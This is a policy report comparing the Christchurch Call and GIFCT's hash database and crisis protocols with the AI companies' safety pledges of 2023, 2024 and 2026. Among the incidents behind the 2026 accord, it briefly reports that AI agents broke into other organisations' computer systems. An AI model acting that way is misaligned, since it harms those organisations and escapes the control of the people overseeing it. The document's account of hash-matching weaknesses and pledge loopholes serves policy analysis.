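# Voluntary industry coalitions formed after a crisis: the Christchurch Call, shared hash databases and frontier AI safety commitments

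## The Christchurch attack and the coalition that followed

The Christchurch Call is a voluntary pledge to eliminate terrorist and violent extremist content online. Governments and technology companies adopted it in Paris on 15 May 2019, two months after a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast the killings live on Facebook. The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) does much of the companies' joint work under the pledge. Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded this industry body in 2017 and made it an independent non-profit after the attack. GIFCT runs a shared database of hashes, which are short codes calculated from files. A company can use a hash to recognise a copy of a file without being sent the original. Some people involved in the coalition have since proposed it as a model for governing frontier AI, the most capable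 general-purpose AI models at a given time.

### The attack and the copies

The gunman, a white supremacist acting alone, attacked worshippers at the Al Noor and Linwood mosques during Friday prayers on 15 March 2019. He also released a 74-page manifesto. Within days, Facebook published an account of the broadcast, *A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack*, by Rosen, its vice-president for product management. Rosen reported that the live video drew fewer than 200 views and that the first user report came 29 minutes after the stream began, 12 minutes after it ended. Facebook removed the video within minutes of hearing from the New Zealand Police, by which time it had about 4,000 views. The Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, says the video was on the site for an hour.

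Facebook had two ways of catching such a stream early, and both failed. The first was detection software, which needed many thousands of examples of each kind of footage to learn from, and footage of this kind was rare. Loosening the filter would have overwhelmed reviewers with thousands of false alarms, since a livestreamed video game can look much like a real shooting. The second was user reports. Facebook prioritized reports about streams still on air, but it prioritized reports about a stream that had just ended only if the user selected suicide as the reason. The people who reported the Christchurch video chose other reasons, so their reports went through slower procedures. Rosen had an interest in making the failure look hard to avoid, but he conceded this gap in the rules.

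By then the video had spread beyond Facebook. A user of 8chan, an anonymous message board, had posted a link to a copy on a file-sharing site before anyone alerted the company. *Update on New Zealand*, by Facebook's deputy general counsel (Sonderby, 2019), reports that the company removed about 1.5 million uploads over the next 24 hours and blocked most of them before anyone could see them. The rest got through because matching software compares new uploads with footage it already holds, and the footage kept changing. The software had worked well on Islamic State propaganda, which a hard core of followers shared but broadcasters and ordinary users mostly did not. Some people edited the Christchurch video to evade detection. Many more made it harder to detect without meaning to, by filming a television with a phone, recording their own screens, or re-cutting the clip to attract visitors to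 their websites. Facebook found more than 800 visually distinct versions and resorted to an experimental tool that matched the soundtrack instead of the picture.

Facebook shared those 800 versions with other platforms dealing with the same video, through a database the industry had announced more than two years earlier.

### What existed before

That database was a response to Islamic State. Between 2014 and 2017 the group recruited openly on Twitter, Facebook, Tumblr and Reddit, whereas Al-Qaeda had kept to trusted networks. *Fighting Terror with Tech* (Fink and Saltman, 2025), written by two GIFCT directors, cites an estimate of 30,000 foreign recruits from more than 85 countries by December 2015. That month the European Commission launched the EU Internet Forum, which brought governments and social media companies together. In Washington, two senators introduced a bill that would have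 required the companies to tell law enforcement about any terrorist activity they found. The White House sent the heads of the FBI and the National Security Agency to Silicon Valley in January 2016.

Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube announced the shared hash database on 5 December 2016. Abdollah's Associated Press report, *Tech companies move to target terrorist propaganda online* (2016), described the aim as easing government concerns and heading off the proposed legislation. In their joint statement, Google's *Partnering to help curb the spread of terrorist content online*, the companies said they would share hashes only of the most extreme images and videos, the ones most likely to break every member's rules. Each company would choose what to contribute and would check any match against its own policies before deciding whether to remove it. Microsoft had pioneered similar technology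 in 2009 against images of child sexual abuse, but Abdollah pointed out a difference that has remained an issue for the database. Those images are plainly illegal in the United States, while whether a video promotes terrorism is often a matter of judgement.

GIFCT came six months later, after governments had publicly pressed for it. The leaders of the G7, a group of large industrial democracies, agreed on an industry-led forum in May 2017. On 13 June, the UK and France promised to push the companies to set up the forum urgently, and said they were exploring a new legal liability, possibly with fines, for companies that failed to remove content (UK government, *UK and France announce joint campaign to tackle online radicalisation*, 2017). Ten days later the EU's heads of government went further, writing in the European Council's conclusions that the Council "expects industry to establish an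 Industry Forum" and that legislation should complement the forum "if necessary" (European Council, 2017).

The four companies announced GIFCT on 26 June, three days after that meeting closed. No law obliged them to, and in that sense the forum was voluntary. But their joint announcement lists the G7 and European Council conclusions among the things the forum built on (Microsoft, 2017), and the timing makes it hard to believe that the threat of fines played no part. Fink and Saltman also give a practical reason. Recruiters would contact a target on a large platform, then move them to a smaller, less regulated one, so no single company could follow the whole trail. Company representatives had already started comparing notes during coffee breaks at official meetings.

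The early forum was a consortium managed by four companies. By the end of 2017 it had added 40,000 hashes, and seven more companies had joined the database. Material had to relate to groups or individuals on the United Nations sanctions list for Al-Qaeda and Islamic State. The Christchurch gunman belonged to neither group, so to share hashes of his video, the members had to admit content because of what it showed, regardless of who had made it. They did so within 48 hours. Fink and Saltman add that the forum was outgrowing its four managers even before the attack. The crisis therefore enlarged a coalition that already had members, a working tool and pressure from governments to act.

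### What the signatories promised

Prime Minister Jacinda Ardern of New Zealand and President Emmanuel Macron of France chaired the Paris summit. Their governments had drafted the pledge in consultation with the large American platforms. The full text, which appears in the French Embassy in India's *Christchurch Call* (2019), is about three pages long and contains 25 commitments: five for governments, seven for companies and thirteen for both together.

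Governments promised to

- counter the causes of extremism through education, media literacy and the fight against inequality;
- enforce the laws they already had against producing or spreading such content;
- encourage news outlets to apply ethical standards when they depict attacks;
- support industry standards for reporting that does not amplify the attacker;
- "consider appropriate action" against the use of online services to spread the material.

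New regulation appears only under the last of these, as one option beside voluntary standards and help for small companies.

The companies' promises are more specific. They promised to prevent the upload and spread of terrorist and violent extremist content, and to remove it immediately and permanently. They would publish their rules and enforce them, with an appeals process for users who disputed a removal or blocked upload. For livestreaming, which the attacker had used, they promised "immediate, effective measures". They would report regularly, in measurable terms, on how much content they detected and removed. They would also review the algorithms that might steer users towards such content, although any reporting on this was not to compromise trade secrets. The seventh promise was to coordinate across the industry, for instance by investing in and expanding GIFCT.

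Some of the thirteen joint commitments call for concrete work, such as a process for responding together after an attack, or access for smaller platforms to shared hash databases. Others express little more than goodwill, as when the signatories "affirm" their willingness to keep working together. In the last commitment, they acknowledge that they may wish to cooperate against "a broader range of harmful online content", which left room for a wider remit from the start.

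The Call refers to human rights throughout. Its preamble requires every action to respect freedom of expression and a free, open and secure internet, the commitments on removal and enforcement repeat this condition, and one of the joint commitments is solely about human rights. But the text doesn't define terrorist or violent extremist content. The Observer Research Foundation, reviewing the first year, thought this was a serious gap because governments disagree about what the terms mean and some signatories (it named Jordan and Spain) had used anti-terrorism measures to curtail speech.

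The Christchurch Call also has no means of enforcement. As the Observer Research Foundation put it, a voluntary pledge cannot hold its signatories liable. The text includes no penalty for signatories that break their commitments, and no one is assigned to check. Companies report on themselves, and governments do not have to report.

Amazon, Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube signed a nine-point plan that added some detail, with five actions for each company to take alone and four to take together, according to GIFCT's *Progress Continues for the Christchurch Call to Action* (2021). In the version that X (then Twitter) published, the individual actions include regular transparency reports and checks on livestreaming, which might mean vetting or rating the people who stream.

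### Who signed

Seventeen countries, the European Commission and eight companies supported the Call at its launch. *Christchurch Call* (2019), a report by New Zealand's public broadcaster RNZ, lists the countries as Australia, Canada, France, Germany, India, Indonesia, Ireland, Italy, Japan, Jordan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, Senegal, Spain, Sweden and the United Kingdom. The companies were Amazon, Dailymotion, Facebook, Google, Microsoft, Qwant, Twitter and YouTube. *The Christchurch Call and the Failure of U.S. Leadership*, by the disinformation research group DFRLab, described the Call as the first major multilateral statement that governments and Silicon Valley giants had signed jointly.

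The United States, where those companies are based, did not join at first. The Trump administration endorsed the pledge's overall goals but said it was not in a position to join, citing freedom of expression and of the press. Simon Bridges, New Zealand's opposition leader, argued that the absence of the United States undermined the whole pledge. Ardern disagreed because, she said, the companies were the ones that had to change their practices, and they had signed. The United States joined on 7 May 2021, under President Biden. In *Statement by Press Secretary Jen Psaki*, Psaki (2021) said that the government would take no step that violated the First Amendment, which protects free speech.

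Governments joined faster than companies. By September 2019 another 31 countries had joined, along with UNESCO and the Council of Europe, bringing the total to 48 countries and three international organisations. When two more companies joined later, the New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade's *Zoom and Roblox join the Christchurch Call* reported more than 55 governments and only twelve online service providers.

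### The changes of September 2019

Ardern and Macron gathered the supporters again at the United Nations in New York on 23 September 2019. GIFCT (2019) announced there that it would become an independent organisation with an executive director and its own staff. Its mandate would cover violent extremism as well as terrorism. It soon registered as a charity in the United States, and by May 2021 it had its first director, Nicholas Rasmussen, and 17 member companies. By September 2025 it had more than 35 members.

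GIFCT's independence was limited. The four founding companies took the seats on its new operating board and paid for the organisation, as the World Economic Forum's *New watchdog funded by tech giants will fight against online extremism* (2019) reported. Outsiders had an Independent Advisory Committee, with a non-governmental chair and members from civil society, governments and international bodies, and a looser forum for anyone who wanted regular updates. The United States took a seat on the committee although it had not signed the Call. The digital rights group EFF objected that industry still supplied both the board and most of the money. GIFCT's own announcement describes an "industry-led framework", so the dispute is over whether such a body can police itself.

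The second change was a plan for the next attack. Ardern said that New Zealand had been "left scrambling" in the hours after the shooting, and she presented a shared crisis response protocol that specified whom governments and companies should contact and set common thresholds for action. GIFCT's Content Incident Protocol is a separate arrangement among member companies for attacks whose footage appears on a member's platform. The European Union also had its own protocol, and the New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade's *Christchurch Call* describes the three as an interlocking network. GIFCT rehearsed the shared protocol in closed workshops in New Zealand that December.

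The third change addressed a complaint about how the Call was drafted. Civil society groups had joined the process only a day before the launch, according to the Observer Research Foundation, and had no part in writing the text. Jordan Carter, the head of InternetNZ, which represents internet users in New Zealand, had worried about "a closed-room deal". New Zealand's government agreed to set up a Christchurch Call Advisory Network, which advises the Call's supporters and is separate from GIFCT's committee. *CIS joins the Christchurch Call Advisory Network* (2019), from the Centre for Internet & Society, an Indian research group that joined the network, lists human rights, free expression, counter-radicalisation and victim support among the members' concerns. The network had grown to more than 50 organisations and individuals by November 2023, when one member explained its departure in the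 Internet Governance Project's *Withdrawal from Christchurch Call Advisory Network (CCAN)* (2023). That member still thought New Zealand had "responded admirably" to the original complaint.

People compare this history with AI pledges because both involve a public failure, governments that threaten to regulate, a few dominant companies that promise to do better, and an industry body through which they exchange technical information. The two became more alike in September 2026, when six AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House after AI agents had broken into outside systems. *Online Violent Content After Five Years of the Christchurch Call* (Howell, 2024) had already noted that the Call's supporters had taken up AI themselves.

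## How the hash database and the crisis protocol work

Facebook sent other companies hashes of its 800 versions of the Christchurch video, not the footage itself. A hash is useful to the company that receives it only if it still matches after someone has altered the file. The shared database holds two kinds of hash, which differ greatly in how much a file can change before they stop matching.

### Exact copies and near-copies

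A cryptographic hash identifies one exact file. GIFCT's page about the database gives MD5 and SHA-256 as examples. Each is a standard formula that turns a file of any size into a short code. Changing a single pixel in a photograph, or saving it in another format, produces a completely different code. Thorley (2023), in *Advances in Hashing for Counterterrorism*, describes such hashes as having very high precision but low recall, meaning that a match is almost certainly right but they miss any altered copy. They also take little computing power to produce and are quick to search.

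A perceptual hash depends on what a picture looks like, so near-copies get similar codes. One type GIFCT uses for images is PDQ, whose method Facebook has published. The software shrinks the picture to a grid of 64 by 64 brightness values and describes that grid as a mixture of wave patterns, from broad gradients to fine texture. It keeps the strengths of 256 of the coarser patterns and finds their median. Each strength above the median becomes a 1 and the rest become 0s, which gives a 256-bit code. The software also produces a quality score that indicates whether the picture is too plain to hash reliably.

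To compare two pictures, a computer counts the positions at which their codes differ. The codes of two unrelated pictures should differ at about half their positions, or about 128 bits, as two series of coin tosses would. McKeown and Buchanan (2023), in *Hamming distributions of popular perceptual hashing techniques*, compared about 50 million random pairs of photographs and found that average, with a standard deviation of about 8 bits. They then altered 250,000 photographs in seven ways and compared each altered version with its original. Their average differences for PDQ, converted into bits, are as follows.

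| Change to the picture | Average number of differing bits (of 256) | Within a limit of 31? |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy JPEG compression | 2 | Yes |
| Enlargement to 150% | 6 | Yes |
| Reduction to a 96-pixel thumbnail | 18 | Yes |
| Small watermark in one corner | 26 | Yes, but many copies exceed it |
| Cropping 5% from every side | 83 | No |
| Black border of 30 pixels | 101 | No |
| Mirror image | 127 | No |
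| A different picture | 128 | No |

The usual limit is 31 bits. PDQ's developers recommend it, according to the documentation for a version of the software on pkg.go.dev, a catalogue for programmers, though other accounts of their advice give 30 or 32. If one company has hashed a propaganda photograph and a user uploads a compressed copy to another platform, the two codes differ by about 2 bits and the second company gets a match. If the user first trims a thin strip from each edge, the codes differ by about 83 bits and the company gets no match, although a person would hardly notice the change. Compression disturbs only fine detail, which PDQ mostly ignores, but cropping also changes the broad patterns because it moves everything in relation to the frame.

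The Australian Federal Police ran a similar test on 225,887 images from ten child abuse investigations, with the matching limit set at 30 bits (Dalins, Wilson and Boudry, 2019, *PDQ & TMK + PDQF*). PDQ recognised 99.96% of the images after a change of file format, but it missed just over half after the testers stamped a large, opaque police logo in the corner. Removing less than 5% of an image was enough to defeat it. Its developers had designed it to handle alterations that weren't meant to evade detection, and the testers judged it strong for that purpose. After Christchurch, though, people altered the footage both with and without the intent to evade detection.

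### What a looser threshold costs

A company could catch more of the altered copies by accepting larger differences between hashes. Dalins and colleagues tried comparing cropped images with additional hashes for rotated and mirrored versions of the original. They found that this would require a limit of nearly 60 bits and warned that both the higher limit and the extra hashes would produce more false matches.

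To catch half of the cropped photographs in McKeown and Buchanan's test without adding hashes, a company would have to raise its limit to 84 bits. If the differences between unrelated pictures follow a bell curve with the average and spread that they measured, about 4 pairs in 100 million would fall within that limit by chance. Because a company compares each upload with all of the roughly 329,000 images in the database, about one innocent upload in 70 would match something. A platform that receives a million pictures a day would have to review about 14,000 false matches daily. At 31 bits, there would be practically none under the same assumption.

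The differences between real pictures' hashes don't fit a bell curve neatly. The closest pair in McKeown and Buchanan's random sample differed by only 10 bits, possibly because the collection contained two versions of one photograph (they had removed only exact duplicates). In a larger comparison of 35 fingerprinting methods, *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni, 2026) found that most false matches came from near-copies in a product catalogue. Terrorist propaganda probably has the same problem, since groups reuse flags, logos and layouts. Kazempourradi and colleagues advise services with millions of items to allow no more than one false match in 10 million comparisons. At that rate, the best image method they tested recognised only about three-quarters of the altered copies.

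*PIXELMOD* (2024), a study of misleading images on Twitter, concludes that the right threshold depends on the collection and on what counts as similar. It notes that researchers tracking Covid-19 material on WhatsApp in Pakistan had used 40 bits. A company with many reviewers can use a looser threshold than one with few. No threshold can distinguish a news report from a propaganda channel when both show the same frame, because their hashes will match perfectly.

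### Images, video and text

GIFCT uses PDQ and PhotoDNA for images. PhotoDNA, an older method from Microsoft, requires a licence. Facebook released PDQ for free in August 2019, less than five months after the Christchurch attack, along with a video method called TMK+PDQF. In *Open-Sourcing Photo- and Video-Matching Technology to Make the Internet Safer*, Davis and Rosen (2019) hoped that smaller companies would adopt the tools and that different hash-sharing systems could then exchange data.

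TMK, as GIFCT calls it for short, applies a variant of PDQ to 15 frames per second and combines the results into averages that also reflect the order of the frames. The full hash is 258 kilobytes, compared with 32 bytes for a PDQ code, but the first kilobyte is enough to tell most videos apart. A computer therefore compares the first kilobyte of each hash and examines the rest only if the two are similar enough. In the Australian test, TMK worked well on videos whose format, size or quality had changed, but badly on cropped or watermarked ones. Adding a five-second title screen at the start sharply reduced its accuracy. News programmes and people who re-cut footage to attract visitors make these kinds of edits.

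GIFCT hashes text with a method called TLSH, which gives similar codes to similar passages. For a PDF, such as an attacker's manifesto, it extracts the words and hashes those, so a new cover or typeface does not affect the hash. In 2023, Thorley named sound as a remaining gap, and GIFCT put audio analysis on the agenda of a new working group for 2026.

### The path of one file

Suppose a moderator at a file-hosting company finds an execution video made by Islamic State. The company removes the video under its own rules, then checks whether it meets the database's criteria, which have widened several times. If it does, the company hashes the file and uploads the hashes with labels, which can include the type of file, the group behind it and the kind of behaviour it shows. The company doesn't upload the video or any information about the user who posted it.

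Later, someone posts a copy on a video platform. The platform hashes the upload and automatically compares the result with the database. GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report* says that the platform should flag a match for a human reviewer, who confirms that it is the same material and applies the platform's own policies. The reviewer might delete the upload, or leave it up because a journalist posted it. The platform can also record in the database whether it agrees with the labels, for other members to see.

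Adding a hash to the database triggers no action on other members' platforms, and a match does not force a removal. GIFCT lets each member decide how to use the database, if at all. This protects companies from one another's mistakes only if they review the matches. A company could presumably set its software to delete every match without human review, and an error by the company that added the hash would then spread to its platform. Members have also made little use of the feedback tool. By the end of 2025, about 2% of hashes had any feedback, nearly all of it in agreement.

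Only GIFCT and members that have signed an information-sharing agreement can use the database. The 2025 report names 23 companies and services that were connected or in the process of connecting, including Meta, Google, Microsoft, Discord, Dropbox and Zoom. GIFCT had 39 members by then. None of the seven that joined in 2025, including TikTok and the AI developer Anthropic, is on the list.

In its 2024 report, GIFCT states that it stores no source data from its members' platforms, so a hash can be checked only against the copy held by the company that submitted it. Each company keeps removed content for a limited period, partly because of privacy law. Some members withdraw the hash when they delete the content. If they don't, other companies continue to match uploads against a file that nobody can inspect. A platform that gets a match can still look at the new upload, but someone reviewing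 the database might have only a hash and a label. *Do You See What I See?* (2022), a study of automated content analysis, described the database as closed to independent review or audit.

GIFCT says the files are left out to protect privacy, and its public material describes hashes as impossible to turn back into pictures. Researchers disagree. Kazempourradi and colleagues cite attacks that have rebuilt recognisable images from PDQ and PhotoDNA codes. *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks* (2024), which tested both methods, concluded that the codes protect privacy sufficiently and that earlier studies had overstated the leak. Thorley was more cautious than his organisation's website, writing that hashes "cannot be easily reverse-engineered" and acknowledging signs that AI systems could reverse some types. It seems safest to assume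 that a perceptual hash reveals something about a picture, perhaps enough to embarrass a victim shown in it, but that a rough reconstruction would be a poor substitute for the original for a reviewer checking a label.

### What the database contained at the end of 2025

At the end of 2025, the database held about 2.4 million hashes of about 408,000 distinct items: 329,000 images, 79,000 videos and 200 texts. Each item had about six hashes on average, presumably because members hash the same item by several methods and each altered copy needs its own cryptographic hash. The number of hashes is therefore a poor measure of how much terrorist material companies have found.

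About 92% of the hashes had a label for behaviour. Among these, the labels were distributed as follows:

- glorification of terrorist acts, 75.6%;
- graphic violence connected with an attack, 16.0%;
- recruitment and instruction, 6.3%;
- imminent and credible threats, 2.1%.

The largest category, glorification, arguably requires the most judgement. Reviewers can usually agree on whether a video shows a killing, but to decide if it glorifies the killing they have to consider who posted it and why.

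About 13% of the hashes had a label for a particular attack, and a hash can have both kinds of label. GIFCT creates attack labels only for attacks whose perpetrators produced footage, and had created thirteen by the end of 2025.

| Attack | Date | Hashes | Share of hashes with an attack label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Udaipur, India | June 2022 | 119,764 | 39.51% |
| Christchurch, New Zealand | March 2019 | 90,772 | 29.95% |
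| Buffalo, United States | May 2022 | 46,280 | 15.27% |
| Halle, Germany | October 2019 | 32,258 | 10.64% |
| Odintsovo, Russia | December 2025 | 6,652 | 2.19% |
| Memphis, United States | September 2022 | 3,703 | 1.22% |
| Eskişehir, Türkiye | August 2024 | 1,378 | 0.45% |
| Volgograd, Russia | August 2024 | 840 | 0.28% |
| Levittown, United States | January 2024 | 757 | 0.25% |
| Glendale, United States | May 2020 | 572 | 0.19% |
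| Pirkkala, Finland | May 2025 | 99 | 0.03% |
| Perry, United States | January 2024 | 41 | 0.01% |
| Louisville, United States | April 2023 | 3 | under 0.01% |

Four attacks account for 95% of these hashes. The numbers reflect how many different files members found and chose to hash, not how deadly an attack was or how many people watched it. A video of one person's murder in Udaipur, released by the attackers, has produced more hashes than the Christchurch massacre. Facebook counted 800 distinct versions of the Christchurch video early on, so most of that attack's 90,772 hashes probably belong to files that look the same to a viewer.

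GIFCT's report for 2024 also gives a total of 408,000 items, consisting of 330,000 images and 78,000 videos. The database then held about 2.3 million hashes. Over the next year, images fell by about a thousand and videos rose by about a thousand, so the total was not simply carried over from the earlier report. The number of hashes grew by about 123,500 in the same period, and GIFCT does not explain why the number of items stayed the same. Only about 6,750 of the new hashes came from the two newly labelled attacks, in Pirkkala and Odintsovo.

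One likely explanation is that members were mostly adding new versions of pictures and videos that the database already covered. Another is that they deleted about as many items as they added. Members do delete hashes, and GIFCT reported that a clean-up before the end of 2024 had slightly reduced the total. Thorley's count from March 2023 also included about 90,000 distinct videos, more than in either later year. Both explanations may be partly right, but the first is more plausible, because GIFCT gives 123,500 as both the number of hashes members added and the net increase. Those figures can be equal only if deletions in 2025 were negligible.

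### The Incident Response Framework

Companies can use the database at any time, but after an attack they need to know quickly that footage exists and what it looks like. GIFCT's procedure for this is the Incident Response Framework. It began with a single level, the Content Incident Protocol, which was modelled on the response to Christchurch. GIFCT later added two lower levels, the Content Incident and, below it, the Incident. In practice it used the Content Incident Protocol when an attacker had broadcast live and the Content Incident when attackers had released recorded video, as in Udaipur. At both levels members could add hashes of the footage to the database. The Incident level covered other attacks with a significant online side, and at that level members shared information but no hashes.

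GIFCT (2025) replaced all three on 24 September 2025. A review had raised concerns about AI-generated content appearing around attacks and about violence by people who radicalise themselves or belong to accelerationist movements, which seek to hasten the collapse of society. Such cases did not always fit a procedure designed for a livestream. GIFCT's *The Incident Response Framework* describes the new types as non-hierarchical, meaning that they represent different situations and not degrees of severity:

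- A Perpetrator Content Incident applies when the attacker or an accomplice has produced material about the attack, such as a livestream.
- A Digital Footprint Incident applies when the attacker had a significant presence online but produced no media as part of the attack.
- An Incident Advisory applies when the facts are very unclear or the event has no obvious end. GIFCT can change it to another type as more becomes known.

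Hashes of the attack footage can be added to the database only in a Perpetrator Content Incident. GIFCT's support for all three types of incident can include situational updates, research, threat briefings and help for individual members.

A Perpetrator Content Incident also requires a formal decision by GIFCT's Operating Board and, "as needed", its executive director. Meta, Microsoft and YouTube held the board's seats in 2024, and Discord and Twitch won elected seats for 2026. Governments and the Independent Advisory Committee have no vote, and GIFCT informs them after the decision. Companies can share information before the board decides. GIFCT (2022) reported that members did so during the Buffalo shooting, before the formal activation.

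The activation after an attack in Montreal in June 2026 followed the usual sequence. GIFCT gathered public information about the attack and the perpetrator, consulted outside experts and passed what it learned to members. It enabled members to share video and still-image hashes of the footage, and it alerted the Canadian government and its own advisory committee. According to GIFCT's *Perpetrator Content Incident Activated in Response to Violent Extremist Event in Montreal* (2026), each company meanwhile searched its own platform and reviewed what it found under its own terms of service, "including instances of the content shared in a range of contexts". GIFCT closed the incident two days after activating it.

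GIFCT decides when to close an incident based on how much time has passed since the violence and on members' reports of attempts to upload new versions of the content. It closed the incident for the Odintsovo attack, during which it alerted the Russian government, after about a day. Members can still add hashes after an incident closes, and GIFCT sends them a bulletin about the attack and the ideology behind it. Perpetrator Content Incidents also end with a debriefing for governments and civil society groups.

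Most attacks that members discuss never lead to an activation. In 2025 GIFCT and its members shared information about 113 violent incidents and activated the framework for 14 of them, in seven countries. Two of the 14, Pirkkala and Odintsovo, involved footage by the attacker and opened the database to new hashes. This brought total activations since 2019 to 35, counting Christchurch as a prototype. The 2024 report lists seven activations for that year, including Mumbai and Aleppo. GIFCT's later lists omit those two but give the same total of 21 through the end of 2024.

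Activations have become much more frequent since then. GIFCT's *Incident Response Activity* lists another 28 between the start of 2026 and 10 November, which brings the total to 63. Ten of the 28 were Perpetrator Content Incidents, compared with thirteen activations that allowed hash-sharing in total from 2019 to 2025. The new framework covers a broader range of events, which may explain much of the overall increase. It less obviously explains the rise in cases with footage, since the old levels already covered both livestreams and recorded videos. More attackers may be filming themselves, or the board may have become more willing to activate.

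## What AI companies have promised since 2023

AI companies have made three main collective safety pledges to governments: at the White House in July 2023, at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and at the White House again in September 2026. All three are voluntary, but they differ in how precisely they describe a company's duties. Only the 2026 accord followed a public failure like the one that produced the Christchurch Call.

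### The White House commitments of July 2023

On 21 July 2023 President Biden announced that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed to eight commitments. ChatGPT had been public for less than eight months, and governments were still working out how to respond. The UK had just announced a summit on AI safety. The law firm Crowell wrote in a client alert, *Private sector helps lead the way*, that it expected the commitments to feature prominently in such international discussions.

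The companies promised to

- test models before release using internal and external "red teams", people who deliberately try to make a model do something harmful;
- work toward sharing information with each other and with governments about risks, dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards;
- invest in security to protect unreleased model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief could use to run a copy;
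- encourage outsiders to find and report vulnerabilities, for instance by paying rewards;
- develop watermarks or other ways for users to recognise AI-generated sound and images;
- publish reports on what their models can do, where they fall short and which uses are inappropriate;
- prioritise research on risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy;
- develop AI that helps with society's greatest challenges.

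Some of the promises are worded much more firmly than others. An outsider could check whether a company had published a report or opened a reward scheme. It would be much harder to show that a company had failed to "work toward" sharing information, since almost any activity would count. That promise did include a firm commitment to set up or join a forum for developing shared standards. Four of the seven companies announced the Frontier Model Forum five days after making it.

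Where the commitments mention particular models, they cover only those more powerful overall than GPT-4, Claude 2 and any other model released at the time. The companies therefore did not promise to test products already in use. The list of dangers for red teams to examine was far-sighted, however. Besides biological and chemical weapons and hacking, it includes the effects of connecting a model to other systems and tools, and a model's ability to copy itself.

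The text sets no deadlines and no penalties for breaking a commitment. The companies intended their promises to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. Until then, they would report on their own safety procedures, and nobody was responsible for checking whether they kept their promises.

Eight more companies signed on 12 September 2023. Akin Gump's *White House Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional AI Companies* (2023) lists them as Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability. Apple became the sixteenth signatory in July 2024.

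### The Seoul commitments of May 2024

The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024, at the start of a summit in Seoul. Sixteen companies signed at first: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, G42, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu. Four more joined later, including Nvidia. The original sixteen included companies from China, France, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates, whereas nearly all the 2023 signatories were American.

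The signatories reaffirmed most of the commitments the White House had obtained in 2023, and each took on a new obligation to publish a safety framework. This policy states which severe risks the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. It must set thresholds, the levels at which a risk would be intolerable unless the company adequately reduced it. The company must explain how it chose the thresholds, give examples of situations that would cross them, and monitor how close its models are to them.

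A company might set its threshold at a model that could guide someone with no training in biology through making a dangerous virus. If tests show that a new model gives such a person substantial help, the company adds safeguards, such as a filter that blocks certain answers, and estimates the remaining risk. It can release the model if that risk is below the threshold. If no safeguard reduces the risk enough, the company has promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

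The Seoul promise to stop developing or releasing a model could cost a company more than any other promise in the three AI pledges, because keeping it might mean abandoning a finished product while competitors released theirs. The 2023 commitments did not require any company to stop. Under the Seoul text, the company still makes every judgement itself, because it chooses the thresholds, runs or arranges the tests and decides whether its safeguards are adequate. Thresholds should reflect input from trusted outsiders, including the company's home government "as appropriate", but a company could keep the promise by setting a threshold that no model is likely to reach.

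The companies were to publish their frameworks by the next summit in the series, held in Paris in February 2025, which gave the original signatories just under nine months. Unlike the 2023 commitments, the pledge set a date after which anyone could check whether a company had published its framework. It was harder for the public to judge whether the company was following it. Signatories promised to be transparent about how they applied their frameworks, except where disclosure would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the public benefit. They also promised to explain "how, if at all" outsiders took part in assessing their models, wording that allows a company to reply that no outsider did.

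Under the commitments, a company may change its approach as the science develops if it publishes the change and its reasons. Some flexibility was sensible because people knew little in 2024 about how to measure these risks, but it also allows a company approaching an inconvenient threshold to move the threshold and still comply. The commitments include no penalty for a breach and don't appoint anyone to decide whether one has occurred.

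Both pledges mostly addressed predicted risks, that models might help make weapons or might one day evade control, and neither responded to a disaster caused by AI. The Christchurch Call responded to a specific failure, so its drafters could write a promise about livestreaming. The White House accord's drafters were in a similar position in 2026.

### The signing of the 2026 accord

Over the summer of 2026, several companies disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' computer systems. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) called these incidents the most alarming run of AI safety failures so far and described the accord as Washington's response. President Trump hosted the heads of the leading companies for lunch on 29 September and published the signed accord that night on Truth Social, his social media site.

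The agreement has two names. The White House calls it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the president's preferred term for AI of every kind. The document itself is titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), which quotes much of the text. Reports differ on whether it is one page long or two, and Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, explains that one of the two pages holds the signatures. The six companies' promises therefore fit on a single page, compared with about three pages for the Christchurch Call.

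Trump signed alongside Nvidia's Jensen Huang, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, Google's Sundar Pichai, Anthropic's Dario Amodei, OpenAI's Greg Brockman and Elon Musk. Accounts disagree about which company Musk signed for. Basu, Mascellino and webindia123 name xAI, while Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development* gives "SpaceXAI". When the White House met the signatories in December, it listed SpaceX. Musk founded xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, according to the Associated Press report by Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The names therefore refer to one signatory, and SpaceX now has to carry out the promises. Its board would presumably form the committee that the accord requires.

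Stan (2026) reported in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* that Microsoft and Amazon sent representatives to the meeting but did not sign. Both had signed the 2023 and 2024 pledges. The accord has six signatories, all American, the fewest of the three AI pledges. All six had already joined the Seoul commitments.

The title of Stan's article refers to Zuckerberg's unusual role in the accord. He reportedly proposed it at a state dinner for China's president, Xi Jinping, and then drafted it. Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge*, traced the idea to the same dinner, citing an unnamed source, and dated it to the week before the signing. If these reports are right, the text took only days to write, and its first author headed one of the companies it was meant to restrain. By contrast, governments wrote the Christchurch Call and consulted the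 companies.

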